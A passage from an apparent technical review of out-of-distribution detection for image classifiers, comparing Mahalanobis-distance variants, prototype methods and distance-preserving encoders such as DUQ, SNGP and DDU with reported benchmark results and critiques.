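*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) derives a detector from this distance. Lee and colleagues assumed that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own average and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. If all classes are equally frequent, Bayes' rule then makes the probability of class c proportional to exp(−½(z − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_c)). As with the squared distances earlier, the term common to all classes, here zᵀΣ⁻¹z, cancels, which leaves exactly the form of a softmax layer. Lee and colleagues therefore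 suggested that the features of an ordinary trained network might follow such Gaussians. This is a reason to try the assumption, but it does not prove it, because other distributions lead to the same form.

Their score is minus the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any class average. It can detect an input like the one at (−6, 0) because it keeps the term that the softmax cancels. Computing the score requires no retraining. A developer runs the training set through the network, averages the features of each class and estimates one covariance matrix.

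Lee and colleagues found that picking the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax, which supports the assumption to some extent. The distance also beat both Euclidean distance and the top softmax probability at distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from those in another object dataset. When the unfamiliar inputs were house numbers, FPR95 was 67.5% for the top probability and 45.5% for Mahalanobis distance. Two additions reduced the Mahalanobis figure to 3.6%. One alters each input slightly in the direction that raises its score, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The other combines distances from several layers. Either addition alone gave an FPR95 below 9%, so most of the improvement over the softmax came from the additions, not from measuring by spread.

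The shared covariance matrix also fits awkwardly with the argument for the method. It distinguishes directions but not classes, so the same displacement from the prototype gives the same distance for a compact class and a varied one. The classes share a matrix because there is too little data to estimate one for each. With 1,024 features, a covariance matrix has 524,800 separate entries, and ImageNet has little more than a thousand training images per class.

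### Subtracting what all classes have in common

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) investigated why the score often fails on near-OOD inputs. They split the squared distance into one term for each direction in the feature space. Their encoder had been trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the unfamiliar inputs came from CIFAR-10. On average, the unfamiliar images were clearly farther from the class averages only in the 120 directions where the features varied most. In the remaining directions, familiar and unfamiliar images were at similar distances, but those directions still made up much of the total squared distance.

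Uninformative directions can add enough noise to hide an unfamiliar input. As a rough calculation, if the features are Gaussian, each direction adds about 1 on average to a familiar input's squared distance, with a variance of 2. A thousand uninformative directions therefore add about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. An unfamiliar input that scores 20 higher in the informative directions would be very hard to detect.

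The proposed fix, Relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features without regard to class and subtracts the squared distance to it:

relative distance to class c = (squared distance to class c) − (squared distance to the training data as a whole).

In a direction where the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel. The remainder measures how much better the input fits a particular class than it fits the training data in general. In the CIFAR experiment, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811.

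Ren and colleagues also compared both distances with the top softmax probability, on networks that had trained only on the familiar data.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Mahalanobis AUROC | Relative Mahalanobis AUROC | Top probability AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| DNA sequences | DNA sequences of other classes | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |

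Plain Mahalanobis distance did worse than the softmax on all three, and the relative version did only slightly better than the softmax on the photographs. Its advantage over the plain version also depends on the encoder. When Ren and colleagues trained a large pre-trained image model further on CIFAR-100, plain distance scored 0.944 and the relative version 0.931. They suspect that this further training removes most of the features that don't help tell classes apart, which leaves little for the relative version to subtract.

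In principle, the subtraction can hide how unusual an input is. If the input is extremely unusual in a direction that all classes share, it is far from both Gaussians, and the subtraction largely cancels the deviation. The score then loses some of the information about absolute distance that made Mahalanobis distance attractive.

### Why the length of the features matters

The plain score also works much better on some networks than on others, for no obvious reason. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of images its creators checked to ensure none belonged to a known class. The first classifier labeled 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly but accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images as familiar. The second was less accurate, at 84.5%, but accepted only 31.3%.

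They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. In the first network, lengths varied much more, both between and within classes, than they would if the features were Gaussian with a shared covariance. Images with short feature vectors received small distances whether or not they were familiar.

Here is a simple example of how this might happen. Suppose one class has feature vectors of length 10 with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and another has vectors of length 40 with a standard deviation of 4 in the same direction. The shared variance is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5, which gives a shared standard deviation of 2.9. An unfamiliar input of length 10 that lies 6 units from the first class's average is six of that class's standard deviations away, but only 2.1 shared ones. A genuine member of the second class that lies 8 units from its average is an unremarkable two of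 its class's standard deviations away, but 2.7 shared ones. The detector therefore rates the genuine member as more unusual than the unfamiliar input.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the averages and the covariance, and does the same to the feature vector of each new input. In the example, both classes then vary by about 0.1. The unfamiliar input is 0.6 from the nearest average and the genuine member is 0.2 away, so they score about 6 and 2. The method discards length, as cosine similarity does, but still measures distance in each direction relative to the spread in that direction.

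Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ready-trained ImageNet models with five unfamiliar datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark.

| Score | Average FPR95 over 44 models |
|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 52.7% |
| Distance to nearby training examples | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, rescaled features | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

Rescaling improved the plain score on 41 of the 44 models. One model, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, contributed a large share of the average gain, but the average gain without it is still about 6.6 percentage points. On NINCO, which has no mislabeled familiar images to distort the result, the average gain was 10.9 points. On eight CIFAR-100 models, the average FPR95 fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

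The exceptions fit the explanation fairly well, since two of the three models that didn't gain came from a training recipe that already produced feature lengths close to what the Gaussian assumption predicts. Rescaling also fixed failures on images that should be very easy to reject. Images of a single color or of simple noise produce weak activations, so their feature vectors are short. The NINCO comparison included 17 tests with such images, and a score failed a test if it accepted at least 10% of the images. On the first network, the plain score failed 10 of these tests with the original features and none with rescaled features.

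Once the features have equal length, the plain score does better on average than the relative one. It was also better on photographs of textures, which look least like ImageNet's objects, in the three models for which Müller and Hein give separate results by dataset. This is consistent with the idea that subtracting the common background hides large deviations.

Rescaling makes the classes' spreads more alike, so a shared spread fits them better, but it still doesn't give each class its own. Before rescaling, the familiar test images that the first network's detector wrongly rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes. Afterwards they came from 728, so the mistakes were distributed more evenly, though some classes still had more than others. Müller and Hein report that attempts to fit more flexible mixtures of Gaussians to pre-trained ImageNet models haven't succeeded so far. A Gaussian that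 fits the features better can even be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, as a later section explains.

### Several prototypes, or every training example

A single average per class can be misleading, however carefully we measure the distance to it. Suppose the photographs of a butterfly species form two clusters, one with open wings and one with closed wings. Their average lies between the clusters, where there may be no photographs of the species, and a photograph of an unfamiliar insect that falls there gets a nearly perfect similarity score. Using a separate prototype for each cluster would avoid this.

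In *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024) introduced PALM, a method that gave each class six prototypes. Training pulls each example mainly towards the prototypes of its class that it most resembles, and pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. On CIFAR-100, PALM's average FPR95 over five unfamiliar datasets was 28.0%, compared with 40.9% for CIDER, a similar method with one prototype per class. Performance improved as the number of prototypes rose from one per class. Extra prototypes had slightly lowered accuracy in the 2018 experiments with learned prototypes, but those experiments measured how often examples from ten known classes were labelled correctly.

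PALM is weaker support for richer prototypes than it seems, because it discards them after training. To score a new input, it computes the Mahalanobis distance to ordinary class averages, using features from an earlier point in the network. The six prototypes help by producing a better encoder, but the premise is that the encoder is fixed. Scoring both methods by distance to nearby training examples gives PALM 30.2% and leaves CIDER at 40.9%, so most of PALM's advantage remains.

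If more prototypes are better, the extreme is to keep every training example. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, described earlier, stored all the examples but counted their labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses their distance instead. It rescales all features to length 1, finds the k-th closest training example to a new input and rejects the input if that example is too far away. Using the k-th closest example rather than the closest makes the distance less sensitive to a single odd example. The method assumes nothing about the shape of a class, so it can handle open and closed wings without anyone choosing a number of prototypes.

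Nearest-neighbor distance assumes that a given distance means the same thing everywhere. This may be why it does worse than Mahalanobis distance on most of the 44 ImageNet models, with an average FPR95 of 48.9% against 42.5%. The gap is wider when both methods use features of equal length. On these models, knowing the spread in each direction seems to help more than knowing the position of every example. On the CIFAR-100 models, nearest neighbors did better than plain Mahalanobis distance, at 50.9% against 52.5%, but Mahalanobis++ again beat both.

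A method that stores every training example also stores unrepresentative ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that some training examples have extreme feature values that lie closer to near-OOD images than to most familiar ones. An unfamiliar image can then look familiar because it resembles one of these examples. Their remedy sets a limit for each feature, based on how far training values usually lie from the average, and moves any stored value beyond the limit back to it. This adds a crude measure of spread to the nearest-neighbor method, which was designed to do without one. In a test with ImageNet as the familiar data, the change lowered the method's FPR95 by 5.65 points on nature photographs, which they class as near-OOD.

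### When prototypes of different classes collide

Giving every class the same number of prototypes doesn't account for some classes being more varied than others. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, retrained PALM on CIFAR-100 and found that some prototypes of different classes had ended up in almost the same place. They counted two prototypes as colliding when their cosine similarity exceeded 0.99. They report 55 colliding pairs involving 9.17% of the prototypes, but a table in the paper lists 55 colliding prototypes. The percentage matches the table, since 55 of 600 prototypes is 9.17%. Typical collisions were between leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, and bus and train.

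Their remedy, APM, decides before training how many prototypes each class gets. A separate pre-trained encoder produces features for the class, and APM fits mixtures with different numbers of Gaussians to them. It then picks the number of Gaussians that best balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. This removed all the collisions and lowered the average FPR95 from 33.4% to 30.1%.

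The starting figure, however, comes from Peng and colleagues' own run of PALM. Lu and colleagues reported 28.0% for the original, which is better than the repaired version. A control experiment also casts doubt on the explanation. When Peng and colleagues kept the same set of prototype counts but assigned them to classes at random, 18 collisions remained and the FPR95 was 30.8%. The 0.7-point difference from 30.1% is smaller than the variation of about 1.3 points they report between runs of APM, so removing the last collisions had little visible effect on detection.

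An input near a prototype shared by leopards and tigers is ambiguous but familiar, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs should accept it. Shared prototypes are a more direct risk to the choice between known classes than to the decision to abstain.

In a second change, Peng and colleagues divide a class's Mahalanobis distance by a number that grows when the examples cluster tightly around its prototypes and the prototypes lie far from those of other classes. Other things being equal, this makes a distant input more likely to be accepted as a member of a compact class, whereas the argument for measuring distance by spread implies that it should be less likely. The FPR95 fell by another 0.8 points, but this is again within the variation between runs, so it doesn't show which principle is right.

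*How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) proposes adjusting the number of prototypes during training instead of fixing it in advance. The method adds prototypes where existing ones represent too much of the data and removes those that don't clearly belong to one class.

### Prototypes at several layers

An input that resembles the training data in the final feature space may differ from it in earlier layers. To catch such inputs, Lee and colleagues combined Mahalanobis distances from different layers. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) also combines layers, but with much simpler prototypes. It averages each class's features at the last three stages of a trained network and rescales the averages to length 1. For a new input, it takes the highest cosine similarity to any prototype at each stage and averages the three values. The method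 needs no retraining, and class averages computed from only 5% to 10% of the training data work well.

Using three stages of the network gave better results than using only the last one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the three-stage method had an average FPR95 of 43.0% over four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 50.9% for Mahalanobis distance. It did better by drawing on more of the network, even though it doesn't account for spread and Mahalanobis distance does.

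Most of that advantage came from photographs of textures, where the FPR95 was 19.6% against 53.1%. Mahalanobis distance was slightly better on photographs of scenes and places. The method also performed poorly when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the familiar ones. With one CIFAR-100 network and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC was 0.676, well below the 0.757 of the top softmax probability. Earlier layers respond more to texture and color than to what an object is. This would explain why they help with unusual textures but not with an unknown animal photographed in the same style as the known ones.

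### MGProto and the density of the training data

The methods so far add a detector to a classifier that makes its decisions in some other way. *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead rebuilds ProtoPNet so that the same prototypes classify an image and indicate whether it is familiar. The results below for this model, MGProto, are from the paper's 2025 revision.

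They consider point prototypes, like those in ProtoPNet, unsuited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, because training teaches the model which class is most probable given an image but not how probable the image itself is. They also found that ProtoPNet's prototypes can lie far from any real patch features during training, which is why accuracy drops sharply when the model replaces each prototype with the nearest training patch. This also matters for detection, because distance to a point far from all real examples is a poor test of familiarity.

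MGProto treats each prototype as the center of a Gaussian and works as follows:

1. For each prototype, compute how well each image patch fits its Gaussian and keep the best value.
2. For each class, take a weighted average of these values over its ten prototypes. The weights are learned and add up to one. The result is p(x|c), the fit of image x to class c.
3. Add up the fits of all classes to get p(x), the overall fit to the training data. Abstain if it is below a threshold.
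4. Otherwise, divide each class's fit by the total to get class probabilities.

The abstention check in step 3 comes before the division in step 4, so it can use the information that the division removes. p(x) is a score, not a probability density, because step 1 keeps only the best patch.

MGProto represents its prototypes as Gaussians but doesn't learn their spread. Every Gaussian has the same fixed variance, 1/(2π), in every direction, so the fit of a patch at distance d reduces to exp(−πd²), an ordinary similarity score based on Euclidean distance. MGProto differs from ProtoPNet in where its prototypes lie. Training estimates each one as roughly the average of the patch features it accounts for, with an extra term that keeps the prototypes of a class apart, so they end up near the centers of real clusters.

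Wang and colleagues compared MGProto with PIP-Net on the same six pairs of datasets that Nauta and colleagues had used. PIP-Net refuses to make a prediction when it detects no recognizable parts.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | PIP-Net FPR95 | MGProto FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Cars | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| Birds | Pets | 8.1% | 7.6% |
| Cars | Birds | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Cars | Pets | 5.6% | 2.0% |
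| Pets | Birds | 12.9% | 8.0% |
| Pets | Cars | 0.9% | 0.08% |

MGProto was better on every pair, though only slightly when birds were the familiar images and pets the unfamiliar ones. The comparison doesn't include ProtoPNet, so we can't tell from it how much better the new prototypes are at detecting unfamiliar images than the point prototypes they replace. Wang and colleagues did compare the two models on labeling birds, where MGProto reached 82.2% accuracy and ProtoPNet 72.4% with the same underlying network.

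The highest class fit might separate familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly than the sum of the fits to all classes. One pair of images suggests this but isn't enough to establish it. In this illustration, a sparrow has a fit of 0.891 to its own species and a total of 2.429, while a dog has a fit of 0.057 to its closest bird species and a total of 1.503. The best fit differs by a factor of nearly 16 and the total by only 1.6, because almost 200 other species contribute about 1.5 in both cases.

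Wang and colleagues also compared MGProto with specialized detectors on CIFAR-10. Its average FPR95 over five unfamiliar datasets was 23.8%, against 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance, 30.8% for nearest neighbors and 21.5% for the best method in the comparison. They attribute MGProto's performance to its use of several Gaussians per class and say that it greatly outperforms GEM, a detector that uses one per class. But GEM's FPR95 was 25.6%, only 1.8 points higher, and the two models were also trained differently.

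## The case for training the encoder to keep unfamiliar inputs apart

Every distance measure described so far uses the encoder's features without changing them. If the encoder gives a fox the same features as one of the training dogs, the fox is as far from every prototype as that dog, so no choice of prototypes, spreads or thresholds can separate the two. Some researchers therefore want to change how the encoder learns.

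### Why classifiers learn to ignore things

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues named this failure feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). They illustrate its cause with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The label depends only on whether x₁ is positive, so the best classifier ignores x₂. It therefore treats the input (1, 1000) the same as (1, 0), although the first is nearly a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training data.

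Whether that is a mistake depends on what x₂ measures. A doctor would want a warning if x₂ is a blood test result, but the classifier is right to ignore x₂ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. We can't tell these cases apart from the labels, because x₂ has no bearing on them in either case. Training to separate known classes doesn't reward the encoder for keeping any other information, and discarding that information often makes the task easier.

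*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect in two dimensions. Each class forms a round cluster, and a star marks a point far from both. An ordinary encoder squeezed the whole plane onto a line, which put the star among the examples of one class. An encoder limited in how much it could distort distances kept the star apart from both classes.

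### DUQ and its gradient penalty

The 2020 paper proposed a prototype classifier, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), that tries to prevent feature collapse during training. It has one prototype per class, called a centroid, and works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the input's features. A learned matrix for each class then converts them into that class's own version, so a class can disregard features that don't matter to it.
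2. The score for a class is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d² is the average squared difference between the converted features and the centroid, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance.
3. The model predicts the class with the highest score and reports that score as its certainty. There is no softmax.
4. Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss is −log K for the true class, where K is its score, plus −log(1 − K) for every other class. If the true class scores 0.9 and the only other class scores 0.2, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33.
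5. After each batch of examples, every centroid moves slightly towards the average of its class's features in that batch. The running average gives the old values a weight of 99% to 99.9%, which keeps the centroids stable.
6. A gradient penalty, added to the loss, makes the scores respond to changes in the input.

The scores don't have to add up to one, so they can all be close to zero, as they would be for the input at (−6, 0) in the earlier example. But this helps only if the encoder puts the unfamiliar input far from every centroid, and nothing in the first five steps makes it do so.

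The penalty is meant to make the encoder keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. Let G be the gradient of the sum of all class scores with respect to the input, which measures how fast the sum changes as the pixels change. The penalty is λ(‖G‖² − 1)², where λ sets its weight. It is zero when the gradient has length 1 and grows as the length moves away from 1. A one-sided version, which penalizes only long gradients, would also be zero for an encoder that gave every input the same features.

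The difference is visible on "two moons", a standard test in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ's certainty was high only on the crescents. With no penalty or the one-sided version, areas of high certainty extended far beyond the data. An ensemble of separately trained ordinary networks gave high certainty almost everywhere except along the boundary between the classes.

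They admit that their explanation of the penalty is speculative. The sum of the scores is a single number, so at any image its gradient points in one direction. A 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 numbers, which leaves 3,071 directions at right angles to the gradient. The penalty doesn't require the model to respond to changes in any of them, so features could still collapse.

The results on real images are mixed. The table gives AUROCs for two pairs of datasets. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

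| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Ordinary network | Ensemble of five | DUQ, no penalty | DUQ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.843 | 0.861 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.906 | 0.933 | 0.861 | 0.927 |

DUQ did far better than an ordinary network on the clothing pictures, but nearly all of the improvement remained without the penalty. The penalty added only 0.007, which is about the size of the variation between runs, and heavier penalties made detection worse. Sit, Keith and Bergen (2024), in *Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method*, later reached 0.951 on the same pair of datasets with a prototype classifier that has no gradient penalty. DUQ's best-known result therefore supports measuring distance to a prototype, not constraining the encoder.

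The results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, are better evidence for the penalty. Without it, distance to a centroid was a worse signal than the ordinary network's softmax, but adding it made distance the better signal. The researchers suspect that photographs within a class vary so much that the encoder has to discard a lot of information to bring them all close to the class's centroid. Keeping more information lowered accuracy slightly, from 94.2% to 93.2%.

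### Limits on how much distances can shrink or grow

DUQ's penalty controls only how one number responds to the input. A more demanding approach limits the distortion of the distance between any two inputs:

L₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ L₂ · d(x₁, x₂).

Here f is the encoder, d is a distance, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. An encoder that satisfies these bounds for all pairs of inputs is bi-Lipschitz. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, two inputs that are 10 units apart must have features between 5 and 20 units apart.

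The lower limit rules out feature collapse because it forces different inputs to have different features. Without the upper limit, a little noise in a familiar photograph could move its features far from every prototype, and the classifier would reject an image it should recognize.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed how to impose both limits on a residual network in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. Each block in such a network adds a correction g(x) to its input x, so its output is h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose the correction changes by at most half as much as the input. If two inputs are 10 apart, their corrections differ by at most 5, so the outputs are between 5 and 15 apart. In general, if the correction changes by at most α times the change in the input, the block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − α and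 1 + α.

Training uses spectral normalization to keep α below 1. At every training step, it estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen limit. For example, if the limit is 0.9 and a matrix can stretch a vector threefold, spectral normalization multiplies all its weights by 0.3.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the blocks' limits multiply. After ten blocks with α = 0.5, the lower limit is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Two inputs 10 apart could then have features only about 0.01 apart without violating the limit.

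Their model, SNGP, combines this encoder with a last layer that is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training examples. They also tested each of these two changes without the other. In one test, the familiar inputs were requests for any of a chatbot's 150 services, and the unfamiliar inputs were requests for something else. Another test used CIFAR-100 photographs as familiar inputs and CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar ones. For that test they report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another ranking measure on which higher is better.

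| Encoder | Last layer | Chatbot requests, AUROC | Photographs, AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.897 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalization | Ordinary | 0.922 | 0.745 |
| Ordinary | Gaussian process | 0.941 | 0.746 |
| Spectral normalization | Gaussian process | 0.969 | 0.801 |

The results on the photographs closely fit the argument for training the encoder. Making the encoder preserve distance and making the last layer respond to it helped only when done together. On the chatbot requests, each change helped by itself, but combining them again worked best.

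In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) asked whether the special last layer was necessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier on a residual network with spectral normalization, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. Each Gaussian has its own covariance matrix, whereas Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector uses one matrix for all classes. The density of a new input under these Gaussians indicates whether it is familiar. If it is, the softmax probabilities indicate whether it is ambiguous. DUQ can't distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, because an input halfway between two centroids gets a low score from both, as an unfamiliar input would.

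With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, DDU had an AUROC of 0.913, about the same as SNGP (0.911) and higher than an ordinary softmax (0.894) or DUQ (0.859). DDU did less well on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of unfamiliar objects chosen because they fool ordinary ImageNet classifiers. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC there was 0.594, which is better than the softmax's 0.507 but not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

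### Whether the limits deserve the credit

Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) provide evidence for these limits from deep kernel learning, which trains an encoder together with a Gaussian process. They proved that its training objective rewards feature collapse. One such model, which used a VGG network without residual connections, had an AUROC of 0.498 at telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers, no better than guessing. A version with a residual network and spectral normalization reached 0.959. A second model went from 0.876 to 0.958 with the same two changes, so neither comparison isolates the effect of spectral normalization.

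Residual connections may account for much of the difference. Each block adds to its input rather than replacing it, which makes it harder for the network to lose information. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that an encoder with a very loose limit behaved much like one with residual connections and no limit, and that both avoided collapse. Tighter limits improved detection on some unfamiliar datasets but not on others.

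The usual justification also has a mathematical problem. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that an encoder can't be bi-Lipschitz if its output has fewer dimensions than its input. Practical encoders nearly always reduce the number of dimensions, for example from 3,072 pixel values to 640 features. In that example, every image has at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features almost unchanged. A step of length 0.01 in such a direction changes the features by on the order of 0.01², or 0.0001. A thousand such steps can take the image 10 units away while the features move by only about 0.1.

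Defenders can reply that the limits only need to hold for realistic images, which make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns. Smith and colleagues offer a different, partial explanation. They prove that a residual block with spectral normalization preserves the distance between blurred versions of two images under certain conditions, mainly that the images differ mostly in their coarse structure. For a whole network, this must also be true of the features at each intermediate layer, which they couldn't prove. If this is why the method works, it should be better at detecting unusual shapes and colors than unusual fine detail.

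### Which distances are worth preserving

Even a perfect guarantee would only preserve distances between raw images, and those distances probably don't mean much. In a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values of 0 and 1, moving a pattern of stripes sideways by one stripe changes all 10,000 pixels and produces a distance of 100. Adding a spot 5 pixels wide changes at most 25 pixels, for a distance of at most 5. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, the encoder must keep the two striped images at least 50 units apart and may put at most 10 units between the images with and without the spot. In a medical scan, however, the new spot would matter more than the shift.

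Liu and colleagues state their theory in terms of a semantically meaningful distance, and argue that the two limits together usually lead a deep network to preserve such a distance. But Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that spectral normalization works with straight-line distance. They suggest this is why stronger limits didn't reliably improve results in their experiments. On rotated digits, DUQ's uncertainty estimates were worse with a heavier gradient penalty. Only one method clearly improved with stronger regularization. It trained the encoder to retain enough information to reconstruct its input, without reference to any distance.

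Their main objection concerns gradual changes such as blur, noise and bad weather. They tested whether each method's uncertainty could separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, again using AUROC. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, softmax entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, scored 0.782, DUQ scored 0.773 and DDU's density scored 0.673. In simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, where the task was to label every pixel, the softmax scored 0.854 and DDU's density scored 0.467, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

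SNGP was the exception, with 0.833 on the corrupted photographs and 0.853 in the driving scenes. Postels and colleagues think this is because SNGP's uncertainty comes from its predictions, while DDU's density depends only on where the features lie. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU, whose designers meant the density to be used with the softmax. But the designers also say that a prediction can't be trusted when the density is low, which was wrong in the driving scenes.

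### When all the training images look alike

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, March 2026) describes a kind of collapse that is likely when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as satellite images or microscope slides of kidney tissue. The features that distinguish a tissue slide from a street scene are the same for every class of tissue, so they can't help the model tell the classes apart. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to represent them.

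To analyze this, they split each feature vector into two parts. One part lies in the class subspace, the few directions that contain most of the variation among training images. There are usually about as many of these directions as classes. The other part, the remainder, is at right angles to the class subspace.

Their theorem concerns nearest-neighbor distance. It assumes that the remainder is small for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with an average squared length of at most τ². It also assumes that the two kinds of input differ by at most a small amount ε within the class subspace, so most of what distinguishes them is in the remainder. Under these assumptions, the distribution of scores for unfamiliar inputs is within a distance of ε + 4τ² of the distribution for familiar ones. This distance is the average amount the scores in one group would have to shift to match those in the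 other. With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.1, it is at most 0.06.

The exact bound is doubtful because the proof mixes distances with squared distances. The proof's steps support a term proportional to τ instead of τ². Suppose familiar inputs coincide with stored examples, and unfamiliar ones differ from them only by a remainder of length 0.1. The nearest-neighbor distance is then 0 for familiar inputs and 0.1 for unfamiliar ones, but the bound with ε = 0 allows a gap of only 0.04. This example also shows that a small gap needn't prevent detection, since a threshold of 0.05 would separate the two groups perfectly.

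In practice, the ordinary variation of familiar inputs within the class subspace easily hides a small remainder outside it. If familiar inputs typically lie 1 unit from their nearest neighbor, adding a remainder of 0.1 at right angles to the subspace increases the distance only to √1.01, or about 1.005.

Mahalanobis distance can detect small deviations in directions with little variance, but the usual way of stabilizing it removes most of that signal. In a direction where the standard deviation is 0.001, a deviation of only 0.01 adds 100 to the squared distance. But the calculation becomes unstable when some variances are almost zero, so developers usually add a small constant to all the variances. With a constant of 0.01, the same deviation adds 0.01²/(0.001² + 0.01), which is about 0.01.

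Yang and colleagues found that the average remainder in conventionally trained models was larger for unfamiliar images in 38 of 40 data splits, and they don't claim that the signal is beyond recovery. Mahalanobis distance was also the best of the eight scores they tried on images from other domains, so it "fails" only in that it does much worse than it could.

### Learning from a broadly trained teacher

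Their remedy is to borrow the missing directions from an encoder that has seen many kinds of images. The teacher is DINOv2, which learned from a large and varied collection of images without labels. The smaller model that learns from it is the student:

1. Run each training image through the teacher, whose weights stay fixed.
2. Average the teacher's features for each class, and remove the directions in which these averages differ. What is left describes how images vary within a class, such as in style, lighting or texture.
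3. Train the student to classify as usual, but also to predict what is left from its own features, with the help of a small extra network.
4. Discard the teacher and the extra network. The finished classifier takes no longer to run than before.

The extra task forces the student to keep information that classification alone would let it discard. The teacher's features determine what the student should keep, whereas spectral normalization treats all pixel differences as equally important. On the satellite images, the effective number of directions in which the student's features varied rose from 8.1 to 15.9.

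The experiments covered eight single-domain datasets. Yang and colleagues report the share of familiar images that a detector rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Familiar and unfamiliar images swap roles compared with the earlier definition of FPR95, but lower is still better. All the results below use Mahalanobis distance.

| Encoder | Images from other domains | Held-out classes from the same domain |
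|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50 with teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, unchanged | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned with teacher | 21.5% | 64.2% |

The teacher nearly halved the false alarms for images from other domains without lowering average classification accuracy. It also helped with held-out classes, such as a type of tissue missing from the training set, but there the detector still rejected 59% of familiar images, too many for it to be of much practical use.

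The table also suggests that broadly trained encoders can recognize images from other domains without special training, as long as they are left unchanged. The original DINOv2 hardly ever confused a familiar image with one from another domain, even though this was the smallest version of the model. But it was the worst of the five at detecting a held-out class, because it had never learned what distinguishes one tissue from another. After fine-tuning, which means further training on the labeled images, it had learned some of these differences but lost most of its ability to recognize images from other domains. None of the five encoders had limits on distances, so it remains open whether spectral normalization would have prevented this loss.

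The loss may be less severe when the training data are more varied. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on CIFAR-100 without constraining its encoder, and it still detected unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 well.

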